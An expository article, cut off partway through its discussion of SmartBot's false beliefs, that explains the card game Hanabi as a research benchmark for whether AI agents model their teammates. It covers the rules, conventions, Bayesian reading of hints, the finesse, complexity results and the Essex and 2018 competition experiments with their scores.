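# Hidden-hand card games as tests of whether AI agents model other agents

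## Hanabi and the idea of agent modelling

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Since 2015, artificial intelligence researchers have used it to test how well agents (programs that observe a situation and act in it) work out what a teammate knows and is about to do. An agent that works with others needs to make such predictions because its best move usually depends on what the others do next. This skill is hard to study outside a game, since an observer seldom knows what each person saw or expected. In a card game, the researcher knows which cards each player could see at every moment, can deal the same cards to a second team, and gets a score at the end.

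Not every game tests whether an agent models other agents. In chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Playing its part of the equilibrium guarantees the program a minimum result against any opponent. As Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge*, Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because the value of a player's choices depends on how its teammates respond to them.

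### Agent modelling and theory of mind

Agent modelling is predicting what another agent knows, intends or will do, and using the prediction to choose one's own action. Many researchers still call it "opponent modelling", even when the other agent is a partner, because much of the early work concerned chess and other contests. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes some part of what the agent has observed so far and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or the type of player it is. A model that predicts actions gives P(*a* | *H*), the probability that the other agent takes action *a* after the history of observations *H*, which the agent can use in its own planning. If the model predicts only a type, such as "defensive", the agent can pick a ready-made strategy that works well against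 that type.

A model can meet this definition without representing the other player's beliefs or intentions. One of the oldest methods, fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, counts how often the other player has chosen each action and predicts the same proportions in future.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars and cannot see the road ahead. The driver asks why the others have stopped and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing. Attributions can also be nested, so that a first-order attribution about what another person believes becomes a second-order one about what that person believes I believe.

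Theory of mind is therefore one of several ways to model an agent. Albrecht and Stone describe a planning framework that separates "sub-intentional" models, which map observations directly to action probabilities, from "intentional" models, which represent the other agent as having beliefs about the situation and about the agents around it. With an intentional model, agent A chooses a move by simulating agent B's decision, given what A believes about B. That simulation requires B's expectation of what A will do, which requires a guess at what B thinks A expects, and so on. The program stops this recursion at a fixed depth by assuming a default, for instance that all actions are equally likely. It then works back up, choosing the best action at each level, until it reaches A's own move. The method assumes that B is rational and reasons less deeply than A.

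A Hanabi score may not be enough to tell whether a player has tallied its partner's habits or reasoned about its partner's beliefs, because both kinds of player may predict the same move and earn the same points.

Authors also count orders of theory of mind differently. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) assigns "zero-order" theory of mind to an agent that only draws on another agent's history, and defines a first-order agent as one that models a zero-order agent. By this definition, an agent can have a form of theory of mind without attributing any beliefs. The following sections use the narrower sense, in which first-order theory of mind means having a belief about what someone else believes.

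### The rules

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, yellow, green, blue and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5.

Each player receives five cards in a two- or three-player game and four cards in a four- or five-player game. Players hold their cards facing outward, so that only the other players can see them. The remaining cards form a face-down deck. At the start of a two-player game, each player sees only the five cards in their partner's hand, out of fifty in total. Here, "hidden information" means facts that some players can see and others cannot, such as the cards in a player's hand. It does not include the cards in the deck, which are hidden from everyone.

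The team shares eight information tokens and three lives. Play goes clockwise, and on each turn a player must give a hint, discard a card or play a card.

Each hint uses one information token, so a team with no tokens left cannot give one. The player chooses one teammate, names one colour or one number, and must point to every card in that teammate's hand that matches. If the player names yellow, the teammate also learns that the other cards are not yellow. Abacusspiele's German rules for *Hanabi* (2021) permit a hint that a hand contains no blue cards, but Bard and colleagues rule this out.

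Discarding a card wins back one token. The player puts a card from their own hand face up on the discard pile, which everyone may look through at any time, and draws a replacement without looking at its face. A team that already has all eight tokens may not discard. A careless discard can permanently lower the highest score the team can reach. Each colour has only one 5, so a team that discards it can take that colour no higher than 4. A team that loses both green 2s gives up four points, because it can no longer play any green card above the 1.

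To play a card, a player lays one from their own hand on the table, possibly without knowing what it is. If it is the next number in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Completing a stack with a 5 returns one information token, if the team has spent any. Players draw a new card after every play or discard, so the size of the deck limits how long the game can last.

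A game ends immediately when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. Otherwise, after somebody draws the last card, every player, including the one who drew it, takes one final turn. The score is the sum of the highest numbers on the stacks, so stacks that have reached 3, 1, 2, 2 and 5 are worth 13 points. The maximum is 25.

The exception is a game that ends on the third lost life, which researchers call a bomb-out. Under Abacusspiele's rules, the team scores zero however many cards it has played. Under the French rules, Bauza's *Hanabi* (2016), the team loses but gets no numerical score. In much of the research, the team keeps its points.

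Taken strictly, the rules allow players to communicate only through hints, but both publishers invite each group to decide what else to allow, and a French group might permit a remark such as "I still know nothing about my hand". People also leak information unintentionally. Bard and colleagues mention eye movements and the time a partner takes to decide. Programs that exchange only legal moves have none of these channels unless a researcher adds one.

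### Policies, conventions and teams

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A model that predicts a partner's actions is therefore an estimate of the partner's policy.

A convention is a shared understanding that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. For example, a group might agree that a colour hint that identifies a single card means "play this now", although the hint conveys only the colour. Bard and colleagues add that a convention also gives meaning to the absence of a hint. If players always give a certain hint in a certain situation, a player who does not receive it can conclude that the situation has not arisen.

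In self-play, whether in training or in evaluation, a team consists of copies of one agent, while in cross-play it consists of separately trained or written agents. Copies share their conventions because they share their whole policy, and each could predict its partner by working out what it would do itself. Separately made agents can't rely on this method. Human players know both situations. Some play for years with the same friends or study written guides to conventions, while others play with strangers and work out the meaning of a hint as they go.

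### From the card table to a research benchmark

The French designer Antoine Bauza published Hanabi in 2010. *A Cooperative Benchmark* calls it a revelation of the 2012 games fair in Essen, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, Germany's game of the year award. The jury liked its mix of cooperation, communication and deduction. According to the Spiel des Jahres page on *Hanabi*, the jurors were fascinated to see groups play together more smoothly with each game and read one another's hints more confidently. In the terms above, these groups were forming conventions.

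The first research on Hanabi followed within a few years. *Solving hanabi* (2015), by Hirotaka Osawa of the University of Tsukuba, used the game to test the distinctively human habit of learning about oneself from other people's reactions. Hanabi suited this purpose because no player sees the whole position, no player directs the others, and the hints are so restricted that a program can use them without understanding natural language.

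A companion paper, Osawa's *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, describes his two-player programs. The simpler one remembered its hints and what its partner could see. It played a card only when it was certain the card would fit, and otherwise discarded a card it knew to be useless or gave a hint. The more advanced one also listed every hand it might be holding when its partner held nothing playable, and computed what the partner would have done a turn earlier on seeing each hand. It ruled out any hand that would have led to a different move from the one the partner made. If one identity for a card appeared more than two and a half times as often as the next most common among the remaining hands, the program treated the card as that one. For example, if no stack has begun and the partner points to a single card as green, most of the hands that explain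 the hint have a green 1 in that place, so the program plays it.

Across 100 simulated games, programs that could see both hands, though not the deck, averaged 24.6 points and programs that moved at random averaged 2.20. The plain program averaged 14.53 and the inferring one 15.85. The gain of 1.32 points is real but modest, given that scores in single games varied by a little over two points around either average. The conditions were also favourable, because the inference assumes that the partner reasons as the program does, and the trial did not test that assumption with a different kind of partner. Osawa also simplified the rules by dropping the bonus token for a finished colour and adding up the stacks even after a third mistake.

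Until 2017, research on Hanabi had assumed that everyone at the table followed the same agreed strategy. That year, Walton-Rivers and colleagues at the University of Essex tested each of eleven programs with seven different kinds of teammates. They found that a search program did far better when it could use a copy of its teammates' program to predict their moves. In 2018, a conference on computational intelligence in games in Maastricht ran a Hanabi competition with one track for teams of identical programs and another for mixed teams.

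Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, made Hanabi a standard benchmark in 2019. They proposed it as a new "frontier" for AI because it emphasises reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions. Their evidence came largely from human players. Even beginners, in their first game, point out playable cards because they realise that the owner cannot see them, and confidently play cards they can only partly identify because they trust that the hint had a purpose. Bard and colleagues admit that the role of theory of mind here is hard to quantify. A program may also reach the same score without reasoning as people do.

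They proposed two challenges. In self-play, one learning process controls every player and tries to raise the team's average score. In ad-hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners. It may watch ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves, and then joins their team for a single game.

The paper came with free software, the Hanabi Learning Environment, which deals the cards, enforces the rules and keeps score. On each turn it gives the agent a string of bits that encodes what that player can see and has learned from hints, and the agent returns an integer that represents its move. A turn takes about a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a learning program can play many millions of games and settle into its own conventions.

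## Why hidden hands call for reasoning about other players

The case for Hanabi as a test of agent modelling rests on its rules. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and the whole team receives one score. They cannot talk freely, and each hint uses a token from a small supply. A team can also play well in many different ways, and a player who knows only one of them may fail badly with a partner who knows another.

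### Facts that only the partner can see

In a two-player game, Alice and Bob each see the other's five cards but not their own. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) count about 62 trillion possible pairs of opening hands in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Once Alice has seen Bob's cards, at most ten million possibilities remain for her own hand, according to Facebook AI (2019), whose researchers built a program that checks them one by one. Bob can see which hand she holds, and his move depends on what he sees, so it gives Alice evidence about her own cards.

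Bob and Alice share one score, so he has no reason to mislead her, whereas a poker player often has reason to mislead an opponent. Alice can assume Bob's hint is meant to help, but she still has to work out whether he wants her to play the card, keep it or throw it away. Bob also has to predict how Alice will read the hint, because a misreading wastes a token and may lose the team a life.

### At most 29 hints

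If hints were unlimited, Bob could name the colour and number of every card in Alice's hand, and she would have nothing to infer. Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints on the way to a perfect score. The team must play 25 of the deck's 50 cards. When the deck runs out, the players hold ten cards between them and have one turn each, so at least eight cards stay in hand. That leaves at most 17 cards to discard, and each discard regains a hint token. The team also starts with eight tokens and regains four by completing stacks (the fifth completed stack ends the game), and 17 + 8 + 4 = 29. By the same count, a five-player team can give at most 22 hints, because 15 cards stay in hand.

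Identifying a card completely usually takes two hints, one for colour and one for number, so 25 cards would need 50 hints at that rate. But one hint can mark several cards, and Walton-Rivers and colleagues note that what hints reveal about unmarked cards can add up over a few turns until a player knows that a card is playable. Players also don't always need both facts, since any 1 is playable at the start of the game whatever its colour. There are too few hints to identify every card, but a team might still do well using only the literal content of hints.

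*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a program can play Hanabi without inferring why its partner made a move. The program was trained to interpret every past move as though a player acting at random had made it. From such a player, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. The program still assumed that both players would act sensibly from then on, so it learned to give useful hints. Playing with a copy of itself, it averaged 20.92 points. It knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. For about another 28% it knew only the number, and inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

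The researchers then trained a second program, which interpreted past moves as though the first program had made them. They repeated this step twice, and the fourth program averaged 24.10. In two-player Hanabi, then, drawing inferences from a partner's choices adds about three points out of 25.

### Reading the choice behind a hint

Suppose a game has just begun. Alice sees no red card in Bob's hand, and Bob points to one of her cards and says it is red. The deck contains ten red cards, three of which are 1s, so based only on what Bob said, the chance that the card is a playable red 1 is 3/10. If she plays it on that basis, she will lose a life seven times out of ten.

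Now suppose Alice knows that Bob likes to point out playable cards. He would give this hint with probability 0.9 if the card were a red 1, and with probability 0.1 if it were any other red card. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it made the evidence, gives

P(red 1 | hint) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

and Alice has good reason to play the card. If Bob had the opposite habit and used colour hints mainly for cards she should hold back, with the probabilities reversed, the chance would fall to 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05. If he picked one of her cards without regard to its value and named its colour, the chance would stay at 0.3. Alice sees the same table and receives the same hint each time. The right move changes because Bob is a different kind of partner.

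The calculation depends on what Bob would have done if the card had been something else, which Alice never observes. Bard and colleagues make the same point about whole strategies: how a player should respond to a signal depends on all the other situations in which the partner would have sent it.

Foerster and colleagues distinguish two levels of meaning in a hint. The first is its literal content, which would be just as true if a random player had given it. The second comes from the partner's choice of this action over the others. Their program, the Bayesian Action Decoder, applies Alice's reasoning to whole hands. After each move, it samples thousands of possible hands and uses its partner's known policy to check which of them would have led to that move. About 40% of the information it gained about the cards came from the second level, and the rest came from literal hints and counting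 visible cards.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) developed a way to detect the second level in recorded games. For each card played, they compute the exact probability that it will fail, given only the hints so far and the cards in view. They then subtract the actual failure rate from the average of these probabilities. They prove that this difference tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses nothing outside the game record, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number meets the third condition. A partner who picks at random among the legal hints slightly violates it, because the number of legal hints depends on the hand. In simulations, this violation shifted the difference by up to about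 half a percentage point.

People are far from zero on this measure. In 425 two-player games from the public site hanab.live, the cards people played had an average literal failure probability of 31.4%, but only 5.3% of them failed. The site's community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference. The programs trained by Hu and colleagues also move further from zero at each level. In the table below, the scores come from Hu and colleagues and the failure rates from Fukushima and colleagues, who replayed the programs.

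| Level of program | Average score with a copy of itself | Literal failure probability of cards played | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal content only) | 20.92 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 23.41 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 23.93 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 24.10 | 22.3% | 2.5% |

The higher-level programs make plays that look riskier when read literally, yet they lose fewer lives. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, examined a fifth program in the series and traced three quarters of the difference to one situation, in which the program plays a card immediately after its partner marks it by colour. Read literally, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail 0.8% of the time.

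This is good evidence that the partner's choices carry extra information, but weaker evidence about how the player uses it. Fukushima and colleagues also tested a hand-written program that plays the card its partner has just pointed out. The program had no model of its partner, but its failure rate was still 15.5 percentage points below the literal prediction when the partner hinted at playable cards.

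### The finesse

Experienced players use a move called the finesse, in which a hint to one player lets another player work out what to do. In a four-player example from Bard and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan take turns in that order. The white stack has reached 1, the red stack has not begun, and both green 2s are in the discard pile. Carol holds a red 2. Bob's most recently drawn card is a red 1, but he knows nothing about it.

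Alice tells Carol that she has a 2. Carol will assume that Alice is pointing out a playable card. The only 2 that can be played now is the white one, so Carol will think her card is the white 2. If she plays it now, she will lose a life.

Bob's turn comes before Carol's. He can see that her card is the red 2 and that she will play it by mistake, and he knows that Alice can see this too. Alice has no reason to lead Carol into an error, so the hint makes sense only if somebody plays a red 1 first. Bob is the only player with a turn before Carol, so he concludes that he must be holding the red 1, in a position where Alice would expect him to look for it, such as his newest card. He plays that card without having received any hint about it. Carol can then play her red 2, so Alice has got two cards onto the table with one token.

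To find this move, Bob has to infer what Alice intends, which depends on what she predicts Carol will believe. Alice has to predict that Bob will make this inference. If he reads the hint only literally, Carol misplays the red 2 and the team loses a life.

A similar move exists in two-player games. The partner marks one card by colour, and the player immediately plays a different card that no hint has marked. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 such plays in the hanab.live games. Going by the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The fifth-level program rarely attempts the move. However, hanab.live players learn the finesse from a published guide that also specifies which card to play, so they can follow a rule ("after a hint like this, play your newest unmarked card") without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Bard and colleagues argue that players could work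 out the finesse without prior agreement, but games between players who have studied it cannot confirm this.

### Good strategies that do not fit together

"Cheap talk" means messages that carry no penalty and have no effect on the game itself. Much of the earlier work on communication between learning programs gave them a channel for cheap talk. Hanabi has no such channel, so every signal is also a move. The Bayesian Action Decoder sometimes plays a card that doesn't fit, losing a life, to inform its partner.

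Alice therefore can't ask Bob what his hint meant, and Bob can't explain his habits before the game. Programs that train together avoid this problem by developing shared meanings for hints, and the rules allow many such meanings. When the Bayesian Action Decoder hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner's next action was to play its newest card more than 80% of the time. After "white" or "blue", the partner discarded its newest card more than a quarter of the time. Bard and colleagues compared two separately trained programs with similar scores. One used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card, while the other used different colours to indicate which card to play.

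Hu and colleagues isolate the problem in a small game where players do have a way to signal without losing points. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no loss, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also end the game for a point or less. Programs trained with copies of themselves used the light, but some used "on" to mean dog and others used it to mean cat. When Hu and colleagues paired programs from separate training runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest lost 10. The program trained to rely on literal content removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner.

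Hanabi offers far more room for such private codes. Hu and colleagues report that programs trained with one method averaged 23.97 points when each played with itself, and 2.52 when programs from different training runs played together.

### Why poker differs

Hidden information alone does not force a player to model anyone. Poker also has hidden hands, but with two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees Alice a minimum average result whatever Bob does. She doesn't need to know which equilibrium Bob has in mind either, because in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, her strategy from one equilibrium and his from another still form an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone.

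Modelling an opponent can still let a player win more than the equilibrium guarantees. Against someone who always plays rock, the random player only breaks even, while a player who notices the habit wins every round. Walton-Rivers and colleagues describe strong poker players as people who play their opponents and exploit their weaknesses.

Hanabi has no such guarantee. A teammate who keeps playing unsuitable cards can use up the three lives and, under the strict rules, reduce the score to zero. Equilibria are also no longer interchangeable, so Alice and Bob can score almost nothing together if each plays their half of a different excellent strategy. Even a team that shares an equilibrium may share a poor one. Bard and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which nobody tries to communicate and everyone ignores what the others do. No player can gain by changing this alone, because a signal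 is useless if no one pays attention to it, and there is nothing to learn from players who send none.

### Several decision-makers, one reward

This kind of problem is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The situation changes with chance and with everyone's actions, each player receives separate observations, and the whole team shares one reward. Each player must choose actions using only their own observations so far. The players may agree on their policies beforehand, but nobody sees all the observations and directs the others during play. Bard and colleagues place Hanabi in a special class, the Dec-MDP, in which the players could reconstruct the whole situation if they pooled what they see.

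Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that decentralized control problems are harder than those with a single decision-maker. If one agent sees everything, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If one agent sees only part of the situation, the known exact methods take exponential time. With two or more agents who see different things, the general problem is complete for the class nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. For the special case that includes Hanabi, their proof covered three or more agents, and the journal version, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, extended the hardness result to two.

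Their proof relies on a puzzle that shows why the agents need a prior agreement. Each of two agents sees one square of an enormous floor and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correctly patterned floor. To avoid losing a point whichever squares they see, the agents must agree in advance on a pattern for the entire floor, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. Hanabi players who rely on a convention likewise need an agreement that covers situations they may never meet.

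Part of Hanabi's difficulty is unrelated to other players. In *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*, Baffier, Chiu and colleagues (2016) analysed a solitaire version in which one player sees her own cards and knows the order of the deck. When the deck can be any size, deciding whether she can complete every stack is NP-complete, even if she can hold only two cards. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

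These theorems describe how difficulty grows in the worst case as problems get larger, but a real Hanabi deck has only 50 cards. Foerster and colleagues report that the best known average for programs that can see their own cards is 24.9 points. So in the actual game, a strong player loses very few points to the difficulty of planning with known cards, though a weak player may lose many.

### Criteria for a good test

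The criteria suggested above for a test of agent modelling also apply to other cooperative games that researchers use for this purpose, such as the card game Yokai and the cooking game Overcooked V2.

1. An agent without a model of its partner should score visibly worse than an agent with one. The agent without the model should be as strong as possible in every other respect, or the comparison will credit agent modelling with gains that come from better card play. The literal-content program of Hu and colleagues, at 20.92 points, is a suitable baseline for two-player Hanabi.

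2. The right move should depend on who the partner is. Alice's red card is worth playing with one Bob and not with another. If all partners follow a single code, an agent can learn the correct replies by rote, and coded strategies do reach high scores in Hanabi without any inference about the partner.

3. The agent needs some way to find out what its partner is like, such as earlier games, the partner's moves so far or a principle that both can be expected to follow. Without any of these, Alice has no grounds for choosing between 0.9 and 0.1, and a low score tells the researcher nothing about her ability.

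4. Enough decisions must turn on the partner's intentions. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated games between hand-written programs, 81.7% of the plays were of cards that literal information already showed to be safe. A player would make those plays with any partner.

5. Other skills should have little effect on the result. Memory is one of them, which is why the software of Bard and colleagues gives agents a record of past hints by default. Planning which cards to keep is another, and the results of Baffier and colleagues show that it can be hard even with every card face up.

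## Players that are given a model of their partner

The most direct way to measure how much a partner model helps is to give a program a perfect one and count the extra points it scores. Walton-Rivers and colleagues did this in 2017 with a search program that could consult a copy of its teammates' program. Other researchers have set a harder task, in which the program has to work out during play who its partner is or what its partner believes.

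### Searching through possible hands

The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations of the game and comparing the average results. The program keeps a tree of the moves and replies it has tried. In each trial, it follows the tree from the current position until it reaches a move it has not tried. It adds that move to the tree, plays the rest of the game quickly, often at random, and credits the final score to every move along the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move with the best average.

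While following the tree, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

V(*a*) + C √(log N / n(*a*))

where V(*a*) is the average score after *a*, n(*a*) is the number of trials of *a*, N is the number of trials that have reached this position, and C is a constant. The second term is large for moves with few trials, so the search returns to them now and then instead of settling too early on a favourite.

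A Hanabi player cannot simulate the game directly, because it does not know what will happen when it plays one of its cards. Information set Monte Carlo tree search (IS-MCTS) deals the player a random hand that fits the hints and the visible cards at the start of each trial, and treats that hand as real until the trial ends.

The search also has to predict the partner's moves. Plain IS-MCTS treats the partner's turns like its own, trying all the legal moves and gradually favouring those that score well. The version that Walton-Rivers and colleagues call the predictor instead runs a copy of the partner's program at each of the partner's turns and plays the move it returns. It does the same in the quick playouts, but its own moves there are still random. The copy uses different random numbers from the real partner, so it follows the same strategy but may make different random choices. The predictor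 needs only a program that takes a position and returns a move, not an account of the partner's beliefs.

### The Essex experiment

Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested eleven programs. Six did no searching; one of these moved at random, and the others worked down a list of rules until one applied. Three more looked one move ahead, then simulated the rest of the game using one of those six to choose the moves. The last two were IS-MCTS and the predictor. Every search program had one second per move.

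The two rule-based programs that matter most here are Piers and Flawed. Piers plays any card that is certain to fit. While the team has more than one life, it also plays a card that is at least 60% likely to fit or, once the deck is empty, whichever card is most likely to fit. Otherwise it gives useful hints and discards useless cards. Flawed was designed to play badly. It plays cards that are only 25% likely to fit and gives hints at random. A teammate can limit the damage by telling Flawed which cards are playable, because it plays safe cards first.

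Each program under test took one seat, and copies of a single partner program filled the others. The seven partner programs included Piers, Flawed and the random player. Each program tested played two games on each of 200 random seeds with every partner, in teams of two, three, four and five players, for a total of 11,200 games. The table shows average scores for five of the eleven programs tested.

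| Program | All games | With Flawed | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.18 | 3.24 | 11.91 | 11.67 | 10.89 | 10.26 |
| Van den Bergh's rules | 10.88 | 3.23 | 10.55 | 11.76 | 10.91 | 10.29 |
| Predictor | 10.74 | 4.82 | 8.36 | 12.14 | 11.43 | 11.02 |
| IS-MCTS | 5.90 | 1.80 | 4.80 | 5.44 | 6.24 | 7.14 |
| Random | 4.59 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 4.30 | 5.83 | 6.53 |

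Giving the search program a copy of its partner raised its average from 5.90 to 10.74. The predictor also scored highest of the eleven programs when paired with Flawed. The next best, a rule-based program called IGGI, averaged 3.26. A program that can simulate Flawed's reckless plays can identify which hints would prevent them.

The predictor came first in games with three, four or five players but fell well behind the rule-based programs in two-player games. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute this to the random moves in its playouts, which tend to end a game quickly with a low score. The predictor's own random moves make up half of a playout with two players, but only a fifth with five. Its copy of the partner was just as accurate in both cases, so the low two-player score was due to the search.

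Piers had the highest overall average without predicting anybody's moves. Even in the larger teams, the predictor led the best rule-based program by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. A predictor that had sensible rules for its own moves as well as the copy of its partner might well have beaten both programs, but the experiment did not include one.

### What the extra points measure

The researchers supplied an exact model of the partner. The experiment therefore measures how much such a model helps one particular search program, but it does not test whether a program can form one by watching its partner. Walton-Rivers and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that future agents should learn their teammates' strategies during play.

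There is also some doubt about where the 4.84 points came from. Walton-Rivers and colleagues argue that the copy removes branches the partner would never choose, so the search spends its trials on games that could happen. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, found a more basic fault in plain IS-MCTS. Suppose Bob holds a playable red 2. Alice can see it, so the card is a red 2 in every trial of her search. Playing it on Bob's turn always earns a point, so the simulated Bob learns to play it whether or not Alice has told him about it, and hints look worthless. In Goodman's four-player games, IS-MCTS with random playouts averaged about 3.9 points with either 0.1 or 3 seconds per move.

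Goodman's remedy was to deal Bob a new random hand, consistent with the hints he has received, each time the search reaches his turn. If the simulated Bob plays an unknown card, he may lose a life, so Alice has a reason to give the hint. With random playouts and three seconds per move, this change alone raised the average to only 5.2. But when Goodman also restricted the search to moves suggested by nine sensible rules, re-dealing Bob's hand raised the average at one second per move from 10.5 to 18.1 with random playouts, and from 8.3 to 19.4 with rule-based ones.

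The remedy gives the search the fact that Bob can't see his own cards, but no information about his habits. The Essex predictor gets the same benefit, because the copied programs choose their moves from the hints they have received. So some of its gain over IS-MCTS probably comes from correcting an error about what any partner knows, rather than from knowledge of the particular partner. Giving the predictor a copy of the wrong partner, such as Piers's rules when the teammate was Flawed, would have separated the two effects, but Walton-Rivers and colleagues did not try this.

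Even an exact copy of a partner's strategy can be useless without the partner's view of the table. Walton-Rivers and colleagues considered testing a five-player strategy in which each hint is a coded message that depends on the hands of all the other players. They left it out because, to predict such a teammate, the copy would need to see the predicting player's own cards, which would break the rules.

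### Working out who the partner is

The inferring program that Osawa built in 2015 also had a ready-made model of its partner, namely itself. The model was necessarily correct because both players ran the same program. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, a later paper from Osawa's laboratory, acknowledges this. For experiments with human partners, the laboratory had to allow for errors in the model, and it limited its analysis to games in which the simulation was likely to succeed. The Essex experiment did not test the inferring program with a different partner either, because the two Osawa programs it included did not make inferences.

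*The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, describes a contest with two tracks. In the Mirror track, each program played with copies of itself. In the Mixed track, it joined copies of one of seven partner programs, and the organisers did not reveal which seven. Each entry played 1,000 Mirror games and 7,000 Mixed games, with 40 milliseconds per move, and a team that lost all its lives kept its points. The software restarted every program before each game, so an entry had to identify its partner within a single game.

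Goodman won both tracks. For the Mixed track he kept the Essex predictor's basic design but replaced the exact copy with a list of ten policies that the partner might be following. Eight came from the Essex study and two were his own. The program starts with a probability for each policy *k* and updates it after each of the partner's moves *m*:

P(*k* | *m*₁ … *m*ₜ) ∝ P(*k*) × L(*m*₁ | *k*) × … × L(*m*ₜ | *k*)

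Here L(*m* | *k*) estimates how likely a player with policy *k* is to make move *m*. The estimates come from a small neural network, which Goodman trained on 1,000 games between players using the ten policies. In each trial of the search, the program draws a policy for each teammate according to the current probabilities and uses it to predict that teammate's moves.

Goodman gave the strongest of his own policies a starting probability about 10¹⁷ times higher than the others. He also capped the evidence from any one move at a factor of a million, so at least three moves had to strongly favour another policy before it could overtake the strongest one. He calls the bonus "rather arbitrary", but it improved results even when the partners were drawn evenly from all ten policies. This program seems to have done better by initially assuming a competent partner than by treating all policies as equally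 likely.

Goodman's entry in the Mirror track averaged 20.57 points, against 17.52 for the runner-up. In the Mixed track the gap was much smaller, 13.24 against 12.85, and the runner-up made no attempt to identify its partner. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (Canaan, Shen and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find a fixed list of rules that scored well with the seven partners from the Essex study. Five of those seven turned out to be in the competition too.

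| Partner in the Mixed track | Among Goodman's ten policies | In the runner-up's training pool | Goodman | Runner-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | yes | yes | 18.09 | 17.57 | +0.52 |
| Van den Bergh's rules | yes | yes | 17.54 | 17.10 | +0.44 |
| IGGI | yes | yes | 17.15 | 17.20 | −0.05 |
| Flawed | yes | yes | 3.48 | 3.31 | +0.17 |
| Internal | no | yes | 13.10 | 13.72 | −0.62 |
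| Evolved | no | no | 18.71 | 18.06 | +0.65 |
| Handcrafted | no | no | 4.61 | 3.01 | +1.60 |

Goodman's lead averaged 0.27 points with the four partners on his list and 0.54 with the other three. If the lead had come from identifying the partner, it should have been largest with the listed ones. However, a listed policy can still be a useful stand-in for a similar unlisted one, and Goodman's program was also the stronger card player, as the Mirror track shows. The organisers concluded that its partner modelling did not seem to have improved its performance, possibly because of the modelling technique or their choice of partners. The published results do not include the same program with partner inference switched off, which would have settled the question.

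The clearest comparison with the earlier experiment is with Flawed as the partner. In 2017, the predictor had an exact copy of Flawed and a full second to choose each move, and it scored about 1.6 points more than the best rule-based program. In 2018, Goodman's program had only 40 milliseconds and had to identify its partner, and it led by 0.17 points.

For 2019, the organisers raised the limit to one second and added a "learning" track. In this track, each partner has the same label, such as A or D, in every game, and the tested program can keep what it has learned about each one. Goodman won the competition again that year, according to *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020).

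### When the model is wrong

SmartBot, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues used as a benchmark, shows how a partner model can fail. It tracks what every player knows about each card, and it interprets its partners' moves by assuming they all follow SmartBot's own rules. This lets it play or discard cards that its partners do not realise it has identified, which saves them a hint. In teams made up of copies of itself, it averaged 23.0 points with two players and 23.1 with three.

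With other partners, SmartBot can form false or even impossible beliefs. For example, a program might read any colour hint on a single card as "play this". If the red stack has reached 2 and a partner with different habits points out a red card only because it is red, the program concludes that the card is a red 3. If it then sees one red 3 in the discard pile and the other in its partner's hand, it has ruled out every possibility for its own card.

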